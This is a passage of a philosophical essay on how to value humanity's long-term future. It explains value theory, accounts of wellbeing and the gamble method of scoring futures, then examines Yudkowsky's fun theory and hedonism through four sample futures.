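# What makes a future good: the absence of suffering or the presence of rich positive experience? The case of fun theory

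## What it means to measure the value of a future

Humanity could last for a very long time, and philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about what would make such a long future good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, holds that a good future is full of varied, challenging and real enjoyment, a view he calls fun theory. Hedonists count only the balance of pleasure over pain. Suffering-focused thinkers put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness, and the strictest among them think that happiness adds no value.

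People in all these camps make claims about which of two futures would be better, and often about how much better. To make such claims, they need some vocabulary from ethics and a way to put numbers on futures. The usual way is to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for a better future.

### Good in itself and good for something else

Money is the stock example of a thing that is good only for what it leads to. It buys a house near a good school, say. The house is good because the children get an education there, and the education may be good for the sake of something further. On the traditional argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) sets out, the chain must eventually reach something that is good and not just for what it leads to. Whatever stands at that point has final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Everything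 before it has instrumental value, which is value for what it brings about. (Many philosophers write "intrinsic" where others write "final".)

Suppose an aspirin ends a headache and does nothing else. It produces nothing of positive final value, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), some philosophers would still call taking it instrumentally good because it stops something bad. So an act can be worth doing even if it leads to nothing good in itself. Knutsson and Vinding, two advocates of suffering-focused ethics, think it plausible that nothing has positive final value and that making things better always means reducing some problem.

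People also disagree about where a given chain stops. John Stuart Mill thought knowledge was valuable for the happiness it brings, while G. E. Moore thought it was good in itself. In 1903, Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing alone and judging whether its existence would be good. The test becomes more practical when one imagines a civilisation that could fill a planet with pleasure and nothing else.

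An axiology is a theory of which states of the world are better or worse than others. It does not by itself determine what anyone should do. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a person can consistently hold that there are no positive goods and that it is wrong to destroy anything. An axiology also does not require objective moral facts. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that a sceptic about such facts can replace the idea of a correct moral view with the preferences he or she would have after an ideal process of reflection.

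### Three accounts of wellbeing

On most accounts, how good or bad a future is depends in large part on how well the lives in it go for those who live them. Philosophers call this wellbeing, and they distinguish what is good for someone from what is good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

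Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, only the intensity and duration of an experience count. In debates about the future, "hedonism" usually means the wider view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences have final value. A hedonist about wellbeing reaches this view by also accepting welfarism, the view that only wellbeing has value. An unseen masterpiece or an untouched forest then matters only through what someone feels.

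Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Someone who wants to write a great novel is better off for having written one, and only dreaming that they had, even for a lifetime, would not satisfy the desire. Parfit's counterexample to the crude version of this theory is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. If more satisfied desire always meant a better life, there would be good reason to become addicted. Hardly anyone accepts that, so desire theorists have given more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, or counted only the desires a fully informed person would have.

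Objective list theorists hold that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desire are good for people, such as knowledge and friendship. William Frankena's 1973 list of things good for their own sake runs from life and health through beauty, love and freedom to "adventure and novelty". Critics commonly complain that such lists are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some theorists reply with a hybrid view, on which the listed things benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them.

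In ordinary life the choice among these theories rarely matters, because money, schooling and health help people on all three. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025, calls this agreement a contingent fact about the present world. A civilisation able to design minds could create beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends, or beings who get everything they want and feel very little. A future full of either kind would be a triumph on one theory of wellbeing and the loss of almost everything of value on another.

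### From goods and bads to the value of a whole

People who agree on what is good and bad in itself could still disagree about the value of almost every future, because a list of goods and bads does not specify how to combine their amounts.

The obvious way to measure the value of a future is to add up the values of what it contains. If John's pleasure is worth 10 and Jane's displeasure is worth −20, the total is −10. Assigning these numbers requires deciding how much pleasure it takes to balance a given amount of pain. Suppose two hedonists evaluate a future with 1,000 units of pleasure and 150 equally intense units of pain. One weighs the units equally and gets 850. The other thinks it takes ten units of pleasure to balance one unit of pain, and gets −500. They agree about what has final value but disagree about whether this future is better than nothing.

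Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, makes this point against all three accounts of wellbeing. Each is usually stated as good minus bad (pleasure minus pain, fulfilled minus unfulfilled preferences, listed goods minus listed bads), so each needs a theory of how a good offsets a bad.

Addition may also be the wrong rule. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. C. D. Broad gave the example of two tunes that are pleasant separately but unpleasant when played together. If Moore is right, a million copies of one happy hour might be worth much less, or more, than a million times the value of that hour. W. D. Ross ranked any amount of virtue, however small, above any amount of pleasure. Similarly, one can hold that some suffering is too severe for any amount of happiness to make up for it. A few philosophers think that certain goods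 cannot be compared on any scale. If so, the question of which future is better will sometimes have no answer.

### The gamble that sets the number

Where a view does rank futures, a standard method can turn the ranking into numbers. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised it to measure one person's preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. They fixed two outcomes as reference points and measured each outcome in between by finding the gamble between those two that would be equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to the future of humanity.

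Their lower reference point is extinction, with the value 0: the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. The upper one is the best feasible future, with the value 1, which means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Now take some future F. Compare a guarantee of F with a gamble that brings the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 the gamble is better, and when it is close to 0 the guarantee is. At some point between, the two are equally good, and that *p* is the value of F:

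v(F) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. War is over, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. All of this fits inside our solar system. Suppose someone compares a guarantee of this future with a gamble between the best feasible future and everybody dying. She prefers the gamble if it has a 99% chance of the best feasible future, but thinks it much worse than the guarantee if the chance is 50%. She finds the two equally good at 80%, so common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 for her. That makes it a mostly-great future, which is one with at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, but not a eutopia, which needs at least 90%.

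Someone else may think that value grows in proportion to the size of a civilisation. The best feasible future might spread over billions of galaxies, making one solar system tiny by comparison. This person might be indifferent between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction only when the chance of the best feasible future has dropped to one in 10,000. That gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001. Both figures are Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations. A value of 0.0001 means that, on this view, nearly all of the distance from extinction to the best feasible future still lies ahead. It doesn't mean that common-sense utopia is bleak, or that this person would find it so.

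If a future F is worse than extinction, no gamble between extinction and the best feasible future is equally bad. To value F, we instead find the gamble between F and the best feasible future that is exactly as good as extinction. If that gamble gives the best feasible future with probability *p*, then *p* + (1 − *p*) × v(F) = 0, so v(F) = −*p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who considers a fifty-fifty gamble exactly as good as extinction values F at −1. Someone who would tolerate only about one chance in 10,000 of F values it at about −10,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill use both numbers for the worst feasible future, to show how much two moral views can differ about how bad it is while agreeing that extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1.

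Assigning 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future is a convention, like the numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead, a future at 0.8 would move to 4.2 and nothing substantive would change. "Twice as good" can therefore only mean twice as far above extinction, and two people who both say 0.8 may have different amounts of value in mind. The method also works only if the best feasible future would be better than extinction, so anyone who denies this has to pick other reference points.

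Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind exist if the ranking meets four conditions, and critics have doubted them.

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. This is already questionable on a small scale. Is it better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty? Whole futures differ in far more ways, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they are assuming a lot.
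- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Larry Temkin has argued against it. The usual defence is that a person with circular preferences would pay to trade round the circle and end up where he or she started, only poorer.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In the words of the researcher Abram Demski, some probability "hits any point between two gambles". People who think that no happiness can make up for torture tend to reject this, because for them even a minute chance of torture is too high a price for a somewhat happier world.
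- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, then putting A in B's place inside a larger gamble cannot make that gamble worse.

As Moorhouse and MacAskill grant, a view that breaks one of these conditions may still be reasonable, but it may not give each future a single number. Assigning a higher number to a risky prospect also doesn't imply that anyone should take the gamble. One can think that the risky prospect is the better one to hope for and also that it would be very wrong to impose the risk on other people.

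### Four sample futures

Four hypothetical futures make the disagreements easier to see. Each lasts a million years. One has no minds in it, and the other three use the same amount of matter and energy.

The *empty* future has no minds and no animals, not even insects, so nothing in it feels anything. Extinction in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense is less empty, since it could leave the animals behind. Knutsson and Vinding, picturing empty space, say nothing is missing and call it "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful", while others see a waste.

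Ten billion people live in the *calm* future at any time, and none of them suffers, falls ill or grieves. They eat simple meals, take walks, sleep well, and on a good day feel mildly content. Nobody falls desperately in love, and nobody has composed or discovered anything for centuries.

The *rich* future also holds ten billion people. Some spend a century on one mathematical problem, some sail the methane seas of Titan, and some write operas for senses that no human has today. They have old friends and real rivals. But at every moment of the million years, ten thousand of them, or one in a million, are in agony that no treatment relieves.

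In the *bliss* future, trillions of computers, each the size of a sugar cube, run simple minds that feel the same ten seconds of ecstasy again and again, with no memory of the last time. This future has no people in the ordinary sense. The minds are never in pain, but they have never learned anything or cared about anyone.

Fun theorists, hedonists and suffering-focused thinkers rank these four differently, and people within one camp do not always agree.

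### A short chronology

Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) with the claim that nature has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and modern hedonists still start from him. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper denied that the two are symmetrical. He argued that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone already doing well. R. N. Smart replied in a 1958 article, "Negative Utilitarianism", whose title is now the usual name for the view that one should simply minimise suffering. Smart objected that a ruler who held this view would have a duty to destroy humanity painlessly if he could.

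The later works deal more directly with what technology might make possible. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce called for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Yudkowsky set out fun theory in blog posts in 2008 and 2009. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do, and what would give their lives meaning, once technology had solved their practical problems. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued in August 2025 that great futures are a narrow target that humanity could miss even if it survives and grows rich.

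## Fun theory: a future is good when people live rich and varied lives

Yudkowsky first wrote about fun theory in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a web page for people who expected technology to give them very long lives and much larger minds, and who worried about getting bored. He later replaced it with a series of blog posts, in which he asks how much fun the universe can hold, whether people who never died would run out of it, and what their days would have to be like for them to want more. By "fun" he means something closer to flourishing than to amusement. *Fun Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the posts, lists love, learning, pleasure and challenge among the many things a fulfilled life needs, and warns against maximising only one of them.

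Fun theory was partly inspired by fiction. George Orwell complained in 1943 that the people in perfect worlds never seem to enjoy themselves. Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when he thought about writing science fiction. He couldn't think of a story he would want to read about a world where a wish removes every problem, and he came to suspect that he wouldn't want to live there either.

### What people would want on reflection

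The theory rests on what people would want for themselves and others after careful thought. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky grants that "it's human nature" justifies nothing and appeals instead to what human beings wish they were. He objects to becoming a contented blob that lies still and feels wonderful because he doesn't wish to become one. According to the LessWrong entry, people can judge values only by the values they already hold, so fun theory has to build on those, though on reflection people may decide to drop some, such as bloodlust.

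*31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky's summary of the fun theory series for novelists and futurists, begins by describing two mistakes people often make when they imagine a good future. They imagine the moment of hearing good news instead of an ordinary day long afterwards. A tired peasant is overjoyed to learn that he will never work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but two months later he may be restless. People also fill paradise with things they think they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns.

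A real improvement may look wrong at first. Benjamin Franklin, brought into the present, would find some of it delightful and some of it horrifying, and Yudkowsky thinks he would be horrified because the world has improved. A reader objected that Franklin might be right to be horrified. Another answered that Franklin's deepest values were much like modern ones, so whatever shocked him would be either truly bad, like nuclear weapons, or the end of a taboo that had stood in the way of those values. A third pointed out that people who hold a taboo usually count it among their deepest values. Yudkowsky has no rule for telling which shocked reactions to trust, and without one, two people can reflect carefully and still imagine different utopias.

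Fun theory combines the three accounts of wellbeing. Its components look like an objective list, but people have to enjoy them, and the reason to accept the list is that well-informed people would want what is on it. This is a problem if someone reflects and wants something else. One reader of the series said that endless orgasm did not horrify them, and that an eternity of proving theorems that made life no easier sounded worse, like the labour of Sisyphus. If that reader still thought so after ideal reflection, it is hard to see what further argument Yudkowsky could offer.

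### The parts of a good life

Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* argues that a good future would clear away low-quality work to make room for high-quality work, rather than eliminate all effort. It takes the usual picture of a technological paradise, which has no challenge in it, and imagines where it would lead. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games. The games take effort, so someone writes programs to help players through the hard parts. Having one programmer make a game harder and another make it easier is wasteful, so the games get easier too, until everyone is staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

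Yudkowsky doesn't think every problem is worth keeping for the fun of solving it. Suppose someone has spent twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning and making friends along the way, and an alien then offers a cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says to take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun in the research. But a civilisation can cure cancer only once, so to fill a million years it needs activities that are good while they are going on. A reader objected that memories are part of a person's present state, so anyone who values a journey could just as well value ending up with the memory of it. Yudkowsky rejects this view because it would make a false memory equally good.

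Yudkowsky holds that the effort, the victory and the experience must all be real. In a race, it matters that the other runners exist, that you could lose, that you are using your own skill and willpower, and that you are conscious of it. He also cares whether the person he loves is a human being or a lifelike chatbot with no feelings, even if he could never find out. On this view, two futures could contain exactly the same experiences and still differ in value, which hedonists must deny.

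A challenge grows dull without novelty. *Complex Novelty* (2008) opens with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and receives a new passion at random intervals. Peer has written over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Now he has carved 162,329 table legs and is perfectly happy. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, since Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he had not learned from earlier ones. His own example of fun is solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time, when a beginner discovers whole ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost undisturbed. Solving it a second time is still enjoyable, but without the shock of discovery. Because each idea can be discovered only once, learning uses up fun, but Yudkowsky argues that minds that keep growing will not run short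 of it.

A person's life should also get better as it goes on. The obstacle is the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to improvements. *Continuous Improvement* (2009) describes studies in which lottery winners were not significantly happier than average within a few years or even months. After six months, people with severed spinal cords were about three quarters of a standard deviation less happy than comparison groups, but they had adapted much better than they expected. Yudkowsky hesitates to edit the treadmill out of the brain because that seems close to tampering with boredom. He first asks whether life could improve fast enough to keep ahead of habituation.

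One reader thought Yudkowsky had confused boredom, which is tiring of the same book every day, with habituation, which is getting a new book every day and no longer being pleased. Yudkowsky makes one exception to his caution. If people inherit a level of happiness to which they always return, so that changes in their surroundings have little effect, he would delete that mechanism "without a qualm". Another reader objected that their own low natural level of happiness was what made them create things.

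Yudkowsky wants a world that fully engages the senses, the body and the brain. It should resemble the savanna where humans evolved more than a windowless office, unless people acquire new bodies and brains suited to some other setting. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, whittled their own flutes and played their own music. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he prefers this kind of life to a utopia where people press buttons whose effects they understand less and less. He wants people to grow stronger by using their own abilities and tools they understand how to build. How far a strength is someone's own is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky had remarked that runners didn't design their leg muscles, so a race between robot cars is a purer contest between the cars' designers than a footrace is between runners. When readers pointed out that the designers didn't design their own brains either, he replied that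 he had claimed only a difference of degree.

People should also steer their own lives, not have them run by more powerful beings, however kind. Yudkowsky suggests choosing good, stable rules at the start that are the same for everyone, instead of managing each life. He doesn't think that more options always help. An easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never takes it. Someone surrounded by very addictive drugs can never let their willpower lapse, even once. Yet he also dislikes overprotection, so he would put dangerous options behind locks that are hard to open, in the hope that whoever gets through will know what they are doing.

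Other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and humans empathize with them as well as predict their behavior. Yudkowsky therefore considers anything that reduces the need for other people, such as an artificially perfect romantic partner, a step in the wrong direction. He would rather slightly change what people are like and what they desire, so that more of them suit one another.

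What happens in a life should have consequences later in it. Playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story, because the episodes are separate. *Singularity Fun Theory* had already described the emotions that a long task calls for. They should be spread through the task, just as the pleasure of food comes from smelling, tasting and chewing it rather than in one burst proportional to the calories. Someone working on a hard problem would feel tension and anticipation as they neared the end of each stage, and some reward for finishing it.

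Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the list is complete. He notes that he never covered humour, and that a world without laughter would be a sad one. He also doesn't show that a single world could satisfy every item, but leaves that as an exercise for the reader.

### Why boredom matters

Yudkowsky discusses novelty at greater length in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), where he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. By boredom he means the tendency to tire of repetition and look for something new. Without it, a mind might settle on one activity and never leave it.

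People do not tire of all repetition, though, and Yudkowsky doesn't want them to. Nobody would want to be bored with breathing, for example. But playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever should be boring, and changing the colour of a few pixels would not make the level new. To explain the difference, he sorts activities by how basic or general they are.

- *Low level*: breathing, cell division, obeying the laws of physics. These allow so little variation that nobody could avoid repeating them, and they support everything else.
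- *Middle level*: particular puzzles, games, journeys and works of art. Novelty belongs here.
- *High level*: thinking, learning from evidence, caring about other minds. These stay the same, but they leave room for an immense variety of particular thoughts and deeds, and a person's identity and values are tied up with them.

Yudkowsky counts something as novel if it can teach a person something their earlier insights don't cover. Someone who got bored with learning from evidence and decided to believe whatever appeared on an internet message board would be looking for novelty at too high a level, in how they form beliefs rather than in what they learn. This is how Yudkowsky thinks boredom should work in the long run. The human brain probably uses something cruder, such as how predictable or effortful a task feels.

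Yudkowsky imagines a chess computer with feelings to show how a varied life could bore a mind that attends to its own workings instead of what it is doing. At first the computer cannot see its own workings, and each game brings new positions and new plans. Then it learns to watch its program run and sees the same evaluation and sorting routines over and over, even though its games are as varied as before. Yudkowsky has a small fear that understanding intelligence would make his own thinking seem just as repetitive, though he doesn't expect it to. A mind that could edit itself could keep its own workings from boring it, much as people already don't get bored of breathing.

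Several readers proposed a simpler rule, that people do not get bored with activities that serve a further goal. Players of *Super Mario Brothers* do not tire of jumping, because jumping gets them somewhere. The rule also explains why people do not get bored with breathing and thinking, without referring to levels, but it is too broad. Production-line workers are often very bored, even though their work serves the further goal of earning wages.

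Yudkowsky thinks people value novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have given humans boredom because exploring was useful, just as it made sex enjoyable because sex produced children, but people still enjoy sex when they use birth control. He contrasts people with an imaginary machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. The machine would look for better methods only as long as searching helped it make more paperclips. As the improvements got smaller, it would search less and eventually use the best method it knew forever, with no sense of loss. Aliens with the same attitude might all endlessly replay the most exciting level of the most exciting game their civilisation had ever found.

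One critic in the comments replied that boredom is useful to almost any agent with a goal, because an agent stuck in a routine misses better options. Yudkowsky can accept that while there is much left to explore, but the two views differ once the search is over. A civilisation that finds its best activity and stays with it has lost nothing if novelty is valuable only as a means, but has lost most of what made its future worth having if novelty is valuable for its own sake.

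### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson asked in the same comments whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning with the same approach year after year, as long as it keeps bringing them money, status and sex. They may want a new car every year and a promotion every two years, but they want these as signs of status and don't expect to learn anything from them.

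One reader replied to Hanson that these people's lives look uniform only from a distance, since they don't eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. Another reader thought that they would find a truly static world unbearable, and that people may value novelty when they think about life in the abstract, even if it seldom guides what they do on a given day. Others argued that people learn without calling it learning, as a football player does when he practises field goals.

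Games provided concrete examples for the dispute over novelty. Some people must have the newest *Final Fantasy*, while others happily race through *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Bowling may be boring by Yudkowsky's standard, yet many people love it. A defender of the theory suggested that devoted players notice finer details each time, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong*, and that playing with friends adds the complexity of other minds. Someone replied that if "novelty" includes watching the same film repeatedly, the theory may need a different word.

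These replies show that hardly anyone wants a life with no variation. They give less support to Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the variation should teach something, since getting a new car every year brings change without insight. The claim can still hold if every small refinement of a bowler's aim counts as an insight, but then Peer's carving of table legs may count too. One reader imagined him reaching the 89,402nd leg and finding something crawling in the wood that his theory of table legs had not predicted.

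Hanson's evidence shows how people behave now, while fun theory concerns what they would want on reflection, so the evidence cannot refute the theory outright. But if many contented people would still choose bowling after careful thought, then by Yudkowsky's own test, a good future would include plenty of bowling. The defender who rewatched *King Kong* suggested putting "error bars" on the acceptable level of boredom, so that a creature somewhat more tolerant of repetition than the average human would still lead a worthwhile life. That seems a sensible change, but fun theory would then no longer specify how much novelty a good life needs.

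### What becomes of suffering

Yudkowsky approaches pain through fiction too. *Serious Stories* starts from advice to writers, such as the rule that every scene must end in disaster. Nobody would choose to live through the *Iliad*, but stories in which everything goes right are painful to read. Yudkowsky asks whether a life in which everything went right would be grating too. Perhaps stories and lives need only striving, not pain, or perhaps the grating feeling is a quirk of human brains that people could remove.

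He then asks whether anyone could delete pain without spoiling pleasure. Orwell suspected that people can imagine happiness only as relief. In Dickens, for example, a poor family is happy over a roast goose because they know hunger. If happiness depends only on contrast, removing the worst experiences would make the next worst unbearable, until a speck of dust in the eye felt like torture. Yudkowsky guesses that this could be avoided. The brain has distinct circuits for positive and negative feedback, and he has never heard that people born unable to feel pain find a shortage of pleasure intolerable. Such people have to check themselves for cuts and burns, but an urge to avoid damage could perhaps protect people as pain does, without hurting. He thinks Pearce is very probably right that technology could abolish suffering.

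As an alternative to eliminating all pain, Yudkowsky describes removing only the pain that grinds a mind down and making people harder to break. Fire would still hurt, and lovers would still part and be miserable. There would be broken legs and even broken hearts, "but no broken people". Starvation and torture would be gone, and pain would at least not outweigh pleasure. In *31 Laws of Fun* he adds that mistakes would have proportionate penalties. Touching a hot stove might raise a painful blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds. He calls this alternative "the path of courage", and it is the one that appeals to him.

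Yudkowsky's main reason is that he doesn't know how many large pieces of human nature one can remove before the rest collapses into something simpler, like a creature that only maximises pleasure. This doesn't make pain good in itself, and the reason would no longer apply if someone found a safe way to remove pain. He also distrusts his own preference, because he has never lived without pain and may just be afraid of a world so different from his own. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery would not think of these as evils their world had already conquered, and might see heartbreak as the next thing to abolish. He asks whether there is any point in delaying the last step if people would always want to take one more, and ends by saying "I don't know."

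Yudkowsky had considered a narrower version of this problem in 2002, when he asked how anyone could do something important for a person they love in a world where nobody is ever in danger. The loved one would have to want something they could not get alone, and want it enough that failing to get it would make them unhappy. *Singularity Fun Theory* suggests that people could either keep a limited amount of unhappiness or adjust their emotions so that giving someone a great benefit felt as satisfying as saving them from disaster. Even then, Yudkowsky thought there was a good case against bringing unhappiness into the future merely because some valued emotions depend on it.

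So a fun theorist can welcome a future with no suffering if it still has challenge, love and real achievement, but not one that removes suffering by getting rid of striving.

### Whether fun can be a measure

An earlier version of LessWrong's *Fun Theory* included the question of how to quantify fun among the theory's questions, but Yudkowsky's posts do not answer it. In 2002 he warned readers not to expect a full mathematical analysis. A sceptic in the discussion of boredom asked whether fun could be measured at all.

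The lack of a natural unit can be overcome, since gambles between extinction and the best feasible future can turn a consistent ranking into numbers. But fun theory doesn't supply the ranking. Suppose we score two lives from 0 to 10 on challenge and on ties to other people. Ana scores 9 and 3, and Ben scores 5 and 6. If we add the scores, Ana's life is better, by 12 to 11. If we multiply them, Ben's is better, by 30 to 27. Yudkowsky's remark about losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness fits multiplication better, because a zero on any component then makes the total zero, whereas under addition it removes only that component's share. He never says which rule he has in mind, and his remark covers only three qualities, so it doesn't settle how to weigh the others.

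In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky imagines a brain that records pleasure as a number in a standard 64-bit computer format. It could register up to 10^308 "hedons", and changing a single bit could make someone about 10^154 times happier. He doesn't know whether a bigger number would create any more real pleasure. How long a mind's life can stay good depends on how much value it gains as it grows, which is just as uncertain. If value grows only with the cube of a brain's size, and a person demands a 2% improvement every year, he calculates that the atoms of the observable universe would last that person about 28,000 years. If a mind can keep its life good by growing at a linear rate, it might last until the end of the universe.

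Even brain scans that recorded every feeling perfectly would not be enough to measure fun. Two runners may feel the same triumph, one after winning a fair race and the other after winning a race that somebody secretly rigged in their favor. Yudkowsky values the fair win more, so a measure of fun would have to track what really happened as well as how it felt. It would also have to specify how much less the rigged win is worth, whether a tenth less or almost nothing at all.

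The zero point, the level of fun above which a life is worth having, matters most when futures differ in how many people they contain. Suppose a life scores 3 on some scale of fun. If the zero point is 0, creating that life adds 3 to the total. If the zero point is 5, creating it subtracts 2. Fun theorists would need to set the zero point and decide whether to add up the value of lives at all.

They would also need a rule for whether a billion people who each discover the Rubik's Cube for themselves have made a billion discoveries or one. A reader of *Complex Novelty* argued that once people can copy insights from one brain to another, an insight will have to be new to everyone to be fun. Yudkowsky praises finding things out for oneself, which suggests that all billion discoveries count, but he doesn't say how much.

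The most serious gap is the lack of an exchange rate between fun and suffering. He comes closest to giving one when he remarks that a single cancer patient's suffering outweighs any fun in working on a cure. That remark leaves open how much suffering all the other joys of a civilisation could outweigh.

### How the four sample futures rank

Without weights, one can still say that a future is better than another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

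| Future | Challenge and novelty | Ties to others | Pleasure | Severe suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | great | deep | varied and often intense | one person in a million |
| Calm | almost none | mild | mild | none |
| Bliss | none | none | extreme | none |
| Empty | none | none | none | none |

This test ranks the calm and bliss futures above the empty one if pleasure has value in itself. It doesn't settle any other comparison. For example, it doesn't rank the rich future above the empty one, because no one in the empty future is in agony.

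Yudkowsky would surely rank the rich future above the bliss future, whose minds are conscious but lack sympathy and boredom, which he also thinks indispensable. Those minds don't remember the previous ten seconds, so each repetition may feel new, but there is never anything to learn from it. He would probably rank the calm future above the bliss future too, because its people at least live with one another and run their own lives, though centuries without a discovery or a new song would strike him as a terrible waste. The bliss future may be only slightly better than the empty one, depending on how much pleasure is worth when almost everything else is missing.

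A fun theorist would most likely rank the rich future first, but with a serious flaw. At any moment, ten thousand of its people are in the kind of pain that the path of courage is meant to eliminate. Ranking it above the calm future means judging that the lives of the other 9,999,990,000 people make up for that agony. Yudkowsky suggests a similar judgment when he says that pain should not outweigh pleasure, but he doesn't say how many sufferers it would take to make the calm future better.

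## The view that only the balance of pleasure and pain counts

Hedonists have fewer things to weigh than fun theorists do. A fun theorist has to compare challenge with friendship, and both with pain. A hedonist has one good and one bad, and in the simplest version an hour of pleasure cancels an hour of equally intense pain. (Whether pleasure can ever be as intense as the worst pain is a separate dispute.)

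In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, the British philosopher Roger Crisp includes in hedonism the claim that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. This claim largely determines how hedonists judge the far future. If pleasantness is all that counts, it does not matter whether a pleasure comes from a symphony or an electrode, whether a person or a computer feels it, or whether anyone has felt it before.

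### The case for hedonism

Someone with a migraine can tell that the pain is bad without a theory. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette builds on this thought in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, arguing that the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain are moral facts that we can observe. Other supposed goods, such as true belief, are harder to observe, because a true belief feels the same as a false one that nobody has found to be false.

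This shows at most that pleasure is good, not that it is the only good. To support the stronger claim, hedonists try to explain why other things seem good in themselves. Knowledge, friendship and achievement bring pleasure so reliably that people come to want them without thinking of the pleasure. Without that pleasure, they lose much of their appeal. For example, a friendship that neither friend ever enjoys or finds comforting doesn't seem to benefit them much.

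Hedonists can also say that fun theorists mistake a human taste for a universal value. A repetitive life is bad for humans because they tire of repetition, but a mind that never tires of anything would lose nothing by repeating the same experience. A species that had never had music might see a concert as people sitting still for two hours and wrongly conclude that nothing good was happening. Humans who see only monotony in an alien kind of bliss may be making the same mistake.

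### From pleasure to hedonium

Suppose that only pleasure and pain have final value, that it doesn't matter who feels them, and that the value of a future is its total pleasure minus its total pain. Matter and energy are limited, so the best future would be the one that gets the most pleasure out of each unit of them.

Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. They spend most of their energy on seeing, moving, remembering and planning, and pleasure comes only now and then. In 2014 Bostrom suggested ways a computer could do better. It could simulate the brain's reward circuits and leave out memory, perception and language. It could also look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery. The extreme case would be hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Carl Shulman introduced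 the word in a 2012 essay, according to *Hedonium*, an entry on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do as much good as they can with their time and money. "Utilitronium" often means the same thing, but it can also refer to whatever a given utilitarian values, such as satisfied preferences. LessWrong describes hedonium as a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in constant supreme bliss. Some people find the prospect wonderful, and others cite it as proof that happiness can't be all that matters.

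Hedonists today have good reason to promote variety, truth and achievement, because bored people are unhappy, deluded people get into trouble, and finishing something difficult feels good. But hedonists value these things only as means to more pleasure or less pain. Once engineers can build minds that don't get bored and can't come to harm, a hedonist would value an hour of discovery no more than an equally pleasant hour of staring at a wall, and would consider the discovery wasteful if it used more energy.

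Mill tried to avoid this sort of conclusion by distinguishing higher pleasures from lower ones, but the distinction does not seem to help a strict hedonist. If poetry gives a better pleasure because it is more pleasant, the sum of pleasure and pain already includes the difference. If it is better for some other reason, something besides pleasantness counts.

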